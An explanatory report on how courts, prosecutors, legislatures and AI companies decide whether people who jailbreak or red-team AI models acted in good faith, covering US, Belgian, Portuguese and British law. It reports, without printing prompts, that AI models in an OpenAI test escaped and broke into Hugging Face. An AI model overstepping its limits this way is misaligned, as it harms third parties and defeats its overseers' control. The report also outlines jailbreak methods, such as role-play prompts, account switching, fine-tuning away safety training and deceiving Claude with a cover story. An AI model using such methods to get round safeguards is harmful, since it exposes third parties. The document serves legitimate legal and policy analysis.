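# How institutions test for good faith in people who probe powerful AI

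## What a good-faith test is and why people who probe AI need one

A good-faith test is a set of conditions an institution uses to decide whether someone who probed a system, reported a flaw or published a finding deserves protection. The institution may be a court, a prosecutor, a regulator or the company that owns the system. These tests developed in computer security, journalism and whistleblowing, where useful work sometimes requires breaking a rule. AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude now raise the same problem, because outsiders find many of their dangerous flaws and searching for a flaw can look just like an attack.

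Probing an AI model means testing it for flaws or dangerous behaviour, often in ways its developer's rules forbid. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and many also run separate filters over the traffic. Anyone who wants to know whether these safeguards work has to try to get past them. Typically the tester opens an ordinary account, sends a request the model should refuse, then varies the wording, the language or the surrounding story and records what gets through. An input that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists what outsiders had found by early 2024, including weaknesses in languages with little training data, models that gave way to persuasion, and undetectable ways to remove safety training through the fine-tuning (extra training) that developers offer to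 customers.

Much of this work is called red teaming, a term that comes from military exercises. In computer security, a red team has permission from the organisation it attacks. The term is broader in AI, where Longpre and colleagues use it for outsiders with or without the developer's consent.

Institutions usually don't test for good faith in people who probe powerful AI. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" in the same list as terrorism and weapons development. They also permit "model evaluation and benchmarking", so a tester has to guess where evaluation ends and unsolicited safety testing begins. Other developers have similar rules. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and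 xAI. They found that all five had clauses against platform abuse, which often covered breaching guardrails, and concluded that the terms would rule out independent research on how easily guardrails break.

### Who probes, and what they risk

People who probe AI are a mixed group. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) interviewed 28 people who set out to get adversarial output from language models, and it included a range of job titles because professional teams for the work barely existed yet. Academics often take up the subject after amateurs do. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study, practitioners commonly said they started because they had watched users get round safeguards and post the conversations online. Hobbyists now have fewer places to post these conversations. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported in December that Reddit had banned its ChatGPT jailbreak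 forum and that X was about to forbid jailbreaking in its terms.

Journalists probe models to document copying or harm. Contracted evaluators probe them by invitation. Johnson (2026), in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, describes how OpenAI vets applicants to its red-teaming network and commissions work from members it chooses, some for as little as five to ten hours a year. Employees probe their own company's models as part of the job, and their trouble usually starts when they take a finding outside the company.

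All of these people are hard to tell from attackers because both groups type the same things. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives an everyday example, "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer sends that request so they can patch the holes before anyone else finds them. A thief who has copied someone else's code can also call it "my code" and send the same request, and the model's answer is equally useful to both.

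A tester whom an institution mistakes for an attacker faces three sanctions. The most common is probably a closed account, because the company can impose it in seconds without going to court. Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly and without warning closed the accounts of an artist who was documenting how its image generator reproduced existing works. Replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars, and the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses. A ban matters more here than on a public website because, as Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) points out, nobody can see a model's output without an account. Researchers often use the same account for their other work. In a conference talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre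 said that researchers without connections at the big laboratories also fear for their chances of a job there. By October 2025 someone had opened a thread on OpenAI's community forum titled "How can I test bad behavior in model APIs without getting banned?"

A civil suit is slower and rarer. The developer could sue for breach of contract or under US laws against hacking and breaking copyright locks. An accusation of hacking can also come up in a case about something else. In February 2024 OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss parts of a copyright case brought by the New York Times, arguing that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" ChatGPT to produce evidence. OpenAI did not allege a breach of any anti-hacking law, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024). The newspaper replied that it was detecting theft, and that it had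 drawn out memorised articles by typing in their opening words or sentences, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024) recorded.

The third sanction is prosecution. Many violations of the US hacking law are crimes as well as grounds for a suit. Some countries also make it illegal to generate certain output, especially some kinds of images, whatever the purpose, and a developer's promise cannot change that.

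### Four forms of protection

Institutions protect testers in four main ways, and these differ most in who grants the protection and who can take it back.

| Protection | Who grants it | Who can withdraw it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor's policy | The prosecuting authority | The same authority, by rewriting the policy | Civil suits and closed accounts |
| Statutory defence | The legislature | The legislature, by changing the law | Whatever the statute does not mention, often closed accounts |
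| Contractual safe harbour | The company whose system is under test | The company, at least for future research | Prosecution, and suits by anyone else |
| Vetted access | The company, to a named person or organisation | The company, under the terms of the grant | Anything outside the approved use |

A prosecutor's policy is a public statement of which cases the prosecutor will decline to bring. The US example is the Justice Department's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a section of the manual for federal prosecutors named after the main hacking law. It directs prosecutors to decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant did, and intended to do, good-faith security research. It ends with a warning that it creates no enforceable rights. It is also unclear how much AI research the policy covers. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, a company that runs programmes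 for outsiders to report security flaws, told Johnson that the wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

A statutory defence is firmer, because a defendant can plead it in court and a judge has to apply it. Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, reviewed ten US state bills on advanced AI in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). None of them contains a safe harbour, which would forbid a developer to treat an authorised test as misuse. Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation, so an authorised test falls outside the risks that developers must plan for. This definition helps researchers, but it does not give them a defence.

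A contractual safe harbour is a company's promise not to take action against people who test its systems in good faith. GitHub, which hosts software code, promises not to pursue civil or criminal action, or notify the police, over "accidental or good faith violations" of its bounty policy. How well such a promise protects testers depends on its terms. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that Meta and Anthropic reserved "sole discretion" to judge whether a tester had acted in good faith; they proposed that AI developers give up that discretion and extend the promise to safety research. The model terms that HackerOne offers to companies bar a company from deciding alone whether a tester acted in good faith and from withdrawing protection retroactively.

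Vetted access begins with an application, whereas the other three protect anyone who meets the conditions, usually with checks made afterwards. OpenAI may grant "specific partners" exceptions to its usage policies after considering who they are, what they propose to do and what safeguards they have. It has also begun to use identity checks to decide who gets fewer restrictions on security work.

### Why institutions infer intent, and from what

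All of these protections depend on what the tester meant to do, which nobody can observe. Criminal courts have long faced this problem. Massachusetts judges tell jurors in a model instruction, *Intent* (2009), that "it is obviously impossible to look directly into a person's mind". Jurors therefore look at what the defendant did and said, and at the circumstances. They may infer that people intend the natural and probable consequences of their deliberate acts, but a judge must not tell them to presume it, because that would shift the burden of proof onto the defendant. Similarly, under New Jersey Courts' *State of Mind* (1993), the state need not produce a witness who heard the accused announce a purpose.

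That method only partly carries over to AI. A jury has a trial record and both sides' arguments, whereas an automated filter may have only a few lines of text and a moment to decide. Inferring intent from consequences also helps little, because a successful jailbreak produces dangerous text whoever typed the prompt. So institutions write down observable criteria in advance and use them as a proxy for intent. These criteria fall into five kinds.

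Status criteria concern who the person is, as shown by an employer, a credential, a verified identity or a place on a register. Stated purpose is what the person claims to be doing. Anthropic's disclosure policy, as Johnson quotes it, covers testing done "for the sole purpose" of identifying a reportable vulnerability, and the Justice Department's definition also begins with purpose. Such a claim is easy to make and hard to verify, and it can even count against an honest person. *Saying "for AI safety research" made models refuse more* tested four models from Anthropic and Google on 100 harmless paraphrasing tasks and found that some refused more often when the request mentioned safety research. The test was small, and newer models have since replaced the ones it used.

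Conduct criteria concern what the tester did. Anthropic expects testers to do only the minimum needed to prove that a flaw exists, and to avoid copying out or deleting data. The general duty is harm minimisation, which means designing a test so that it hurts no one and takes, keeps and spreads as little as possible. This duty applies even to testers whose motives nobody doubts. In July 2026 AI models escaped from a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Simon Blanchette, a lecturer at McGill University, concluded in McGill's *OpenAI safety test exposes gaps in AI governance* (2026) that a safety test can move risk onto third parties who never agreed to take part.

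Disclosure criteria cover when a tester reported a finding and to whom. The usual pattern is coordinated disclosure, in which the tester first tells the party that can fix the flaw and publishes after an agreed period, usually 90 days according to Longpre and colleagues.

The fifth kind of criterion is the absence of threats or private gain. Both the Justice Department and HackerOne exclude research done for extortion. Gain is harder to handle because many companies pay outsiders for reports, so the criterion has to separate a reward the company offered from a payment the tester demanded.

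Institutions can check the five kinds of evidence at different times. They can look at status and stated purpose before anyone probes the system, but they learn about conduct, disclosure and threats only as the work goes on or after it ends. A prosecutor can wait for that later evidence. A company deciding whether its model should answer the next request mostly can't, although it can look at the account's past behaviour.

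### The two errors and who pays for them

Any good-faith test can fail by protecting someone who means harm (false acceptance) or by rejecting someone who does not (false refusal).

When a test accepts someone acting in bad faith, the harm falls largely on third parties. Anthropic has described an espionage campaign in which the attackers persuaded its model Claude that it worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm and was doing defensive testing. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent. The organisations they targeted had no say in whether Claude should believe the story.

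False refusal harms the tester first, then everyone who would have gained from the work. During the July break-in at Hugging Face, staff wanted commercial AI models to help them analyse a log of more than 17,000 events left by the intruder, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff turned to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run without a provider's filters. Fortune (2026) reported a related complaint, that a defender cannot risk having an account flagged in the middle of an incident. Some of OpenAI's security partners had already found its models refusing questions that serve both attack and defence, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).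 When a safety researcher is blocked, the loss is less visible, because a flaw that nobody could report stays in the model.

With the same evidence, an institution can usually reject fewer honest people only by admitting more attackers, and vice versa. Because attackers are rare, even a fairly accurate check can reject mostly honest people. Suppose 10,000 people ask for a less restricted model and 20 of them mean harm. A check that stops 19 of the 20 and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the rest will admit one attacker and turn away 499 honest applicants, who will make up more than 95 per cent of those rejected. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* raises the same difficulty in biology, where a system that looks for weapon-makers can also flag legitimate scientists.

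The developer who sets the threshold has much more to lose from a false acceptance, which can end in a public scandal or a legal claim, than from a false refusal, which typically annoys one customer. Disclose.io's review of the state bills suggests that new law may widen this gap. A developer with a documented duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse an ambiguous request, and most of the bills give it no reason to check first whether the user had authorisation. Disclose.io labels this an inference, and notes that AI companies were refusing such requests before anyone drafted the bills.

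## United States hacking and copyright law

Two US federal laws could make it illegal to jailbreak a chatbot. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or beyond the authorisation they have. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. Security researchers have some protection under each law, and both protections use the same definition of good faith. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, recommended that definition in October 2021 for an exemption to section 1201. The Justice Department adopted it in May 2022 for its policy on CFAA prosecutions, six months before ChatGPT came out.

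Suppose an unpaid researcher opens an ordinary account with a commercial chatbot to test whether it gives worse advice about renting a flat to people with foreign-sounding names. The researcher also tests whether a role-play prompt can get it to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. The company notices and closes the account. The researcher opens another with a different email address, finishes the tests and publishes the results. The researcher's legal risk under US hacking and copyright law depends on a few words in each law.

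### The charging policy clause by clause

The 2022 policy put a longstanding informal position in writing, according to Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research*. Prosecutors have to consider both the defendant's conduct and intent, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ’s Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022) noted. Someone who carefully copies customer records fails on intent if they plan to sell them, and a well-meaning amateur still fails on conduct if they recklessly take down a hospital's network.

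Under the first clause of the definition, the person must have accessed the computer "solely" for the "good-faith testing, investigation, and/or correction" of a security weakness. The clause is partly circular, since it uses "good-faith" to define good faith, so the test depends largely on the word "solely". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected to that word when the department announced the policy. People rarely do research for only one reason. A tester may also want a bounty, a conference talk or a doctorate, or may be angry with the company, and a hostile prosecutor could use any of these motives to argue that the access was not solely for testing.

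There are still reasons to keep the word "solely". If a partial research purpose were enough, a thief who reported one flaw and exploited another could claim protection. Congress also used the word in 1998, in section 1201's permanent exemption for security testing. It may also be less strict than it looks, because it applies only to why the person accessed the computer. A separate clause, with the looser word "primarily", applies to what they did with the results. On that reading, a tester who went in only to look for flaws and later gave a paid talk about them would satisfy both clauses. The policy does not settle the point, though, so testers cannot be sure in advance.

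The second clause requires "a manner designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". This is probably the easiest part to check from outside, since a tester can produce a plan, logs and the dummy accounts used in place of real people's. The word "designed" leaves some room for honest accidents. The clause does not mention harm to the company, so a finding that merely embarrasses the developer should not count against the tester. Our researcher could meet this requirement by publishing how often the chatbot complied and leaving out the pathogen instructions. In the AI studies behind the U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* (2024), testers similarly added warnings, cut harmful outputs short or printed only a few examples.

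The third clause requires the tester to use the information "primarily to promote the security or safety" of that class of devices or services, or of the people who use them. It sets no deadline and does not require the tester to tell the company first. But a tester who never told anyone able to fix the flaw would probably struggle to show that security was the main use.

The policy's one example of bad faith is looking for security holes in order to extort the owners. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* adds that claiming to be doing research is "not a free pass". Bad faith is harder to identify when someone presents the demand for money as a request for a bug bounty.

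The definition does not require any professional status, so a hobbyist qualifies on the same terms as a professor. This matters in AI because amateurs find many of the flaws.

### Van Buren and broken terms of service

A different part of the policy matters more for most people who test chatbots. It builds on the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. His job gave him access to the database, but prosecutors argued that he exceeded that access by using it for a bribe.

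The Court disagreed by six votes to three, holding that people exceed authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or folders. Someone who enters a permitted part for a bad reason does not exceed authorised access. Otherwise, the majority warned, millions of people who broke a website's terms or read the news on a work computer would be criminals. The Court left open whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits or whether only code can.

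Under the U.S. Department of Justice's 2022 policy, whether someone exceeded authorised access depends mostly on code. Federal prosecutors may bring that charge only if code or configuration divides the computer into areas and the defendant knowingly entered one that was closed to them in all circumstances. They may not bring a case based only on breaking the terms of a web service open to the general public, including services with "free or paid registration without human intervention".

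An ordinary chatbot account fits that description. The researcher's jailbreak prompts break the company's usage policy, but under this rule the breach alone should not lead to a federal charge for exceeding authorised access. The same applies to someone who typed identical prompts maliciously, because the rule does not depend on good faith.

The second account is riskier. The department does not treat every breach of contract as automatically ending authorisation. For example, it will not charge someone for using a pseudonym on a social network that forbids them. But authorisation does end once the company expressly revokes it, for instance through a cease-and-desist letter that the person receives and understands. An automated notice that closes one account may or may not be clear enough. If it told the researcher never to use the service again, a prosecutor could treat everything done through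 the second account as unauthorised. The researcher would then need the good-faith exemption.

They would also need it if a prompt exposed another customer's conversations and they kept reading. The department says it may still prosecute cases such as deliberately entering someone else's account.

### Where the policy stops

The policy still appears to be in force. The department has archived the 2022 press release, but in May 2026 the Justice Manual still included the policy's full text, marked as last updated in May 2022. There has been no sign of a replacement since then.

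Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before they bring a charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and must inform the Deputy Attorney General if they want to go ahead against the section's written recommendation. But a defendant cannot ask a judge to throw out a case because the prosecutor ignored the policy.

Good-faith research is also the last of eight factors that prosecutors consider, and a tester who falls outside the definition must rely on the other seven. Some of these could count against an AI researcher. For example, deterrence matters more if the defendant used a "novel or sophisticated technique". Prosecutors also consider whether another jurisdiction would prosecute effectively if the federal government declined. Every state has its own computer crime law, and the policy does not bind state prosecutors.

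It does not bind companies either. The CFAA lets a victim sue, most often by showing losses of at least $5,000 within a year. A developer would struggle to show such losses from a few hundred prompts, although the statute counts the cost of investigating and responding to an incident.

For AI, the biggest gap comes from the phrase "security flaw or vulnerability". The access itself has to be for testing security, and the word "safety" appears only in the clause about how the tester uses the information. The pathogen test has a reasonable claim to qualify, since the researcher is checking whether someone can get round a safeguard against a dangerous use. The rental test has a much weaker claim. Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy list discrimination, inaccuracy, toxicity, copyright infringement and synthetic intimate images among the problems that existing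 protections may not cover, because looking for them is not necessarily a "security" or "safety" activity.

This distinction makes little sense to a tester. One study the Copyright Office reviewed tested jailbreak prompts on thirteen kinds of forbidden request, from malware and hate speech to financial advice. The Register observed that the researchers' techniques did not seem to vary much with the goal. The policy could therefore cover only part of a single afternoon's testing, even if every prompt used the same technique.

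The Justice Department knows about the problem. In April 2024 the head of its computer crime section wrote to the Copyright Office to stress the value of research into the trustworthiness and safety of AI. Later that year Geiger and Chopra reported that the department was exploring protections for people who disclose AI flaws. The definition in the manual had not changed as of May 2026.

### Section 1201 and the refusal of 2024

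Section 1201 forbids circumventing any "technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Circumventing includes decrypting the work and bypassing or disabling the measure. A measure controls access if a user normally has to supply information or go through a process, with the copyright owner's authority, to get to the work. A password is the standard example. Penalties include statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act. Circumvention is a crime only if the person acts wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain, so an unpaid researcher would mainly risk a lawsuit.

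Congress wrote some permanent exemptions into the law and set up a procedure for temporary ones. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the Register's recommendation, exempts classes of works for the next three. People who want an exemption must show that the ban on circumvention stops them, or is likely to stop them, from using the work lawfully.

The security research exemption is temporary. It adds to the definition of good faith a condition that the Justice Department did not copy. The researcher must work on a lawfully acquired device, or on a system whose owner or operator has authorised the research. Someone who buys a router and takes it apart at home meets this condition. A commercial chatbot runs on the company's servers, so the condition can exclude outsiders whose testing the company does not want.

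In the round that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a new exemption for research into bias in generative AI. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council (an advocacy group for which Geiger testified) and a group of academics asked the Office to widen it to "trustworthiness" research, which would cover other harmful outputs. Trade groups objected, including organisations that license the locks on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They feared the exemption would cover disc players containing AI, and a lawyer for film, music and game companies said it would apply to "any computer under the sun".

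The Register narrowed the proposal to generative AI that companies offer as an online service, because all the evidence of obstacles concerned those services. She accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. She still recommended refusing the proposal because, after considering three kinds of safeguard, she concluded that section 1201 was not what hindered the researchers.

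| Safeguard | How researchers get past it | Why the Register thought section 1201 did not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | They open a new account after a ban, or use a colleague's | A valid login does not bypass the lock, even when its use breaks the terms. Most district courts that have considered the point agree |
| Rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send in a given time | They wait longer between requests, or switch internet addresses | The limit does not require a user to supply anything to get in. Waiting is closer to compliance than to circumvention |
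| Guardrails, such as filters, hidden instructions and safety training | They write jailbreak prompts, or fine-tune the model | A "near infinite variety" of prompts gets through without any key, and the system appears to process a jailbreak like any other prompt |

She treated real break-ins differently, saying that a researcher who hacked the login system itself could violate section 1201. She added that her view of new accounts was "not an approval of this conduct".

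The petitioners' evidence did not help them. One study they cited had left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiments because repeated jailbreak attempts got accounts suspended. They also cited the artist Midjourney had banned, who opened two more accounts and finished the project. The Register took both cases as evidence that bans get in the way of research, but neither involved a researcher who had stopped for fear of section 1201. She also quoted a warning from Longpre and colleagues, some of whom were among the academic petitioners, that legal safe harbours "still do not prevent account suspensions".

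She was also wary of an exemption because exempting good-faith jailbreaking from a law would imply that other jailbreaking breaks that law, which she thought was probably untrue. An exemption might therefore have left testers it didn't cover worse off. She had "significant reservations" about letting people circumvent controls on servers they had no legal right to use. Running large numbers of AI queries costs money, and companies might respond by cutting back free or cheap services.

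The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that advises on these exemptions, disagreed in part with the Register. It accepted her view of new accounts and rate limits, but thought that using a jailbreak prompt to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions would count as circumvention, since developers often train chatbots not to reveal them. It also gave more weight to academics who said that section 1201 deterred them. If the Office would not grant a new exemption, the NTIA wanted it to read the existing one broadly, so that a biased output could itself count as a security flaw. The Register declined, partly because nobody had formally asked to expand that exemption and partly because the condition about authorised systems would remain. Suzy Wilson, the Copyright Office's general counsel, told reporters that the NTIA tends to look at policy while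 the Office looks at what the statute lets it do, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes her as saying that the proposed research "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

Although the petitioners lost, Geiger and Chopra called the reasoning good news, because a researcher threatened with a section 1201 suit over jailbreak prompts can now cite the Copyright Office's own analysis. For the researcher with two accounts, that analysis covers both the prompts and the return after the ban. It is weaker than an exemption, because the Register was judging what she called a thin record and a court could read the statute differently. It also doesn't help someone who has to break encryption to study an AI system for bias, which Geiger and Chopra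 think section 1201 probably still forbids.

### The rulemaking now under way

The Register invited AI researchers to return in the next round if they could show that section 1201 was hindering them. That round opened in June 2026. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the first comments on new and expanded exemptions are due 7 December 2026, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and the renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

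The existing security exemption looks likely to be renewed. Four petitions asked for its renewal, and Disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026) found no opposition on file in early September. In October the Copyright Office announced that it intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices.

There is less sign of a second attempt at an AI research exemption. The Office sorted the proposals for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), from an investment newsletter, names six of them, covering captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games (two classes) and repair. None of the six is about testing AI. The 2024 finding would also count against a new petition unless researchers could identify work that section 1201 itself had prevented.

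The Office did confirm in the October notice that an existing exemption lets academic researchers break digital locks to compile training data for AI models, as Gayed reports. That exemption relies heavily on status. The researcher must belong to an accredited, non-profit university or college, or be a student or technician there working under such a researcher's direction. The institution must own the works or hold a lasting licence, keep them secure, and answer reasonable questions from copyright owners about how it does so. These conditions are much easier to verify than a pure motive, but they exclude anyone who works alone, so the unpaid researcher could not use the exemption without joining a university or college.

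### State AI laws

In August 2026, Disclose.io reviewed ten AI bills from seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*. None has a safe harbour for researchers. Four of them, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut, have become law. All of them regulate large developers, who must publish safety frameworks and plan for catastrophic risks, and none creates a new offence for researchers.

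State AI laws and bills can affect researchers through the way they describe a cyberattack. A Michigan bill, and an Illinois bill that has been stuck in committee since April 2025, would require developers to plan for attacks "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose AI model. Neither distinguishes a criminal from a professional tester hired by the target. California's law and several that follow it are narrower, covering a model that carries out a cyberattack "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An attack that a person directs step by step falls outside that description, but an automated scanner that a company uses to test its own network might fall within it.

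Under the California group of laws, a disaster counts only if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Michigan bill sets the casualty figure at more than 100. No authorised test comes close to causing harm on that scale. Disclose.io worries that developers will comply by restricting any capability that could in theory lead to such a disaster, and so restrict routine security work as well.

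Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack excludes authorised tests and borrows from older hacking law. It covers access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization", wording that resembles the CFAA's, but only if the access also impairs the integrity or availability of data or a system. The developer's legal duty therefore depends on whether the tester had permission, which a signed contract can document, and not on the tester's motive. A developer may still block an authorised test.

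Connecticut's definition is even less help to people who test the AI model itself. The researcher with two accounts has no permission from anyone. The researcher's prompts are not a cyberattack under the Connecticut law because they do not damage data or take a system offline, but the company can close the second account as easily as it closed the first.

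## European hacking laws that list the conditions

Belgium and Portugal have written the conditions for good-faith hacking into statute, so testers can read them before starting and courts have to apply them. In the United States, by contrast, a federal prosecutor decides whether a hacker's research was in good faith. The United Kingdom has promised a statutory defence but does not yet have a bill for it. The three European countries differ most on who may use the protection. Belgium and Portugal offer it to anyone who follows the rules, while the British plan, as officials described it to industry in spring 2026, would have covered about 300 people.

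### Belgium and Portugal

Until 2023, Belgian law treated ethical hacking as a crime. An amendment that year allowed any person or company, including the target's own employees, to do it under certain conditions (DLA Piper, 2023). The tester does not need the target's consent (Chambers, *Cybersecurity 2025*, 2025). The current rules are in a law of 26 April 2024, which implements NIS2, the EU's directive on network security. Mondaq's *Protecting ethical hackers under Belgian law* notes that article 23 of the law protects the tester even if the directive does not apply to the target.

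Portugal changed its law through Decree-Law 125/2025, which carries out the same directive. The government published the decree on 4 December 2025 and it took effect on 3 April 2026, according to CIBERIA's *New Cybersecurity Law in Portugal*. It added Article 8-A to the country's cybercrime law. Hackread's *New Portuguese Law Shields Ethical Hackers from Prosecution* calls the article a safe harbour with strict rules. The article lifts the punishment for illegal access and illegal interception if the tester meets every condition.

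| Condition | Belgium | Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | No fraudulent intent and no intent to harm | The sole aim is to find flaws the tester did not create, and to improve security by disclosing them |
| Proportionality | Only what is necessary to verify and report the flaw | Only what is necessary to find the flaw, without disrupting services or damaging data |
| Techniques ruled out | Usually malware, denial-of-service attacks, social engineering, phishing, spam, and stealing or brute-forcing passwords | Malware, denial-of-service attacks, social engineering, phishing and password theft |
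| Pay | None, unless agreed beforehand | No gain beyond ordinary professional pay |
| Whom to tell | The owner and the national cyber authority | The owner, the national cyber authority and whoever is responsible for any personal data obtained |
| Deadline | Outline within 24 hours, full report within 72 | Immediately |
| Deleting data | Within a reasonable time after the report | Within 10 days of the owner fixing the flaw |
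| Secrecy | No publication without the authority's agreement | The tester keeps the data confidential |

The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, the national authority that receives the reports, says that under the Belgian conditions a tester may break into a system, copy or change data and intercept communications, provided each step is needed to show that a flaw exists. If a small demonstration is enough, the tester must stop there and may not use the flaw to see how far into the system they can get. The Centre also lists disproportionate techniques, but only as a guide, because it accepts that proportionality can depend on context.

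Under Belgian law, a tester who finds a potential flaw must send the owner and the Centre a notice within 24 hours that identifies the systems and roughly describes the problem. The full report, with steps to reproduce the flaw, is due within 72 hours of the discovery. A tester who misses either deadline loses the protection. Both deadlines are counted from when the tester should reasonably have known about the flaw, after a reasonable period to check that it is real.

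A tester who wants to publish must apply to the Centre, which consults the owner and considers how serious the flaw is and whether a fix is in place. If the Centre has not decided after 90 days, the tester may assume that it has no objection. Until then, the tester can discuss that type of flaw in general terms but cannot identify the organisation or explain the method. A public body therefore has the final say, whereas many company policies give it to the company whose system has the flaw. A company also cannot narrow the protection through its bounty rules, because the tester may choose the legal procedure instead.

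Belgium requires a written agreement before anyone tests the systems of the intelligence services, the defence ministry, the police, the courts, the most sensitive nuclear sites or the Centre itself.

Belgium and Portugal both try to separate research from extortion by restricting pay. In Belgium, a tester may not try to sell a finding to the owner or anyone else unless they agreed on a reward beforehand. Portugal allows only ordinary professional pay, and it is unclear whether that includes bounties, which could be a problem for freelancers who live on them. But Portugal also exempts testers who have the owner's consent, which a bounty programme normally gives, as long as they report their findings to the national authority.

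### The British promise and the plan behind it

Section 1 of Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime, with no defence for research. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reports that police turned up at the door of Simon Whittaker, a security consultant in Belfast, after wrongly linking his research to the 2017 WannaCry attack. Campaigners have asked for a change since 2020. In January 2025 the science minister, Patrick Vallance, rejected their amendments, saying criminals could use them as a loophole.

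The government's position had changed by 3 December 2025, when the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a statutory defence for researchers who "spot and share vulnerabilities", provided they meet "certain safeguards", according to *Security Minister* (2025) by CyberUp, the industry campaign for reform.

Ministers then spent months on the safeguards. In February 2026 Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, told MPs that a workable defence would have to apply across the whole economy. When one MP asked what counted as ethical vulnerability research, Narayan replied, "I would not wish to define it technically", according to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026). The Conservative opposition had proposed a definition that required an intention to find weaknesses and make the system more resilient. Researchers could share their findings only with the people responsible for the system's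 security, which, read literally, would have ruled out publishing them.

In a House of Lords debate in March, peers objected to a broad defence that Lord Clement-Jones had proposed for people whose actions were necessary to detect or prevent crime, or were justified in the public interest (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). Baroness Coffey accepted the crime part but thought that people use "public interest" to justify too much. Lord Fuller called the amendment "a hackers' charter". He objected that intruders who found a flaw would go free while those who found nothing would be guilty, which he compared to trial by ordeal. He also argued that criminals could automate their attacks with AI and use the same defence for all of them.

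The point about finding nothing is sound and also applies to Belgium. Its guidance lists attempted access among the acts that may be proportionate, but the protection depends on a report, and someone who found nothing has nothing to report. The objection about automated attacks is weaker against a list like Belgium's. To be protected, a criminal who scraped data from thousands of systems would have to notify every owner within a day, and would still have exceeded the limit on copying data.

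Lord Katz replied for the government that it was working on a limited defence to section 1 for "trusted" researchers and had briefed more than 100 industry and expert stakeholders, according to Parallel Parliament. In May 2026 the government included the reform in a National Security Bill announced in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for new laws.

A week later, people who had attended the briefings described the plan to reporters. According to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, the defence would cover only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council, the one body that can award chartered status in the field. Officials put their number at about 300, or 0.4 per cent of the nearly 70,000 people who work in the sector. These researchers could only scan internet-connected systems, and would have to do the work personally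 and stop as soon as they identified a flaw.

Critics objected to nearly every part of the proposed defence. Commercial services such as Shodan and Censys already scan the internet continuously from outside Britain, so the defence would protect scanning that is already widely available. A tester who has to stop at the first sign of a flaw cannot confirm that it is real, and owners routinely want proof before they act. Requiring accredited people to do the work themselves would also clash with how firms operate, because senior staff supervise juniors and automated tools. Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the government, said that a defence tied to certificates would "criminalise the individual, not the act".

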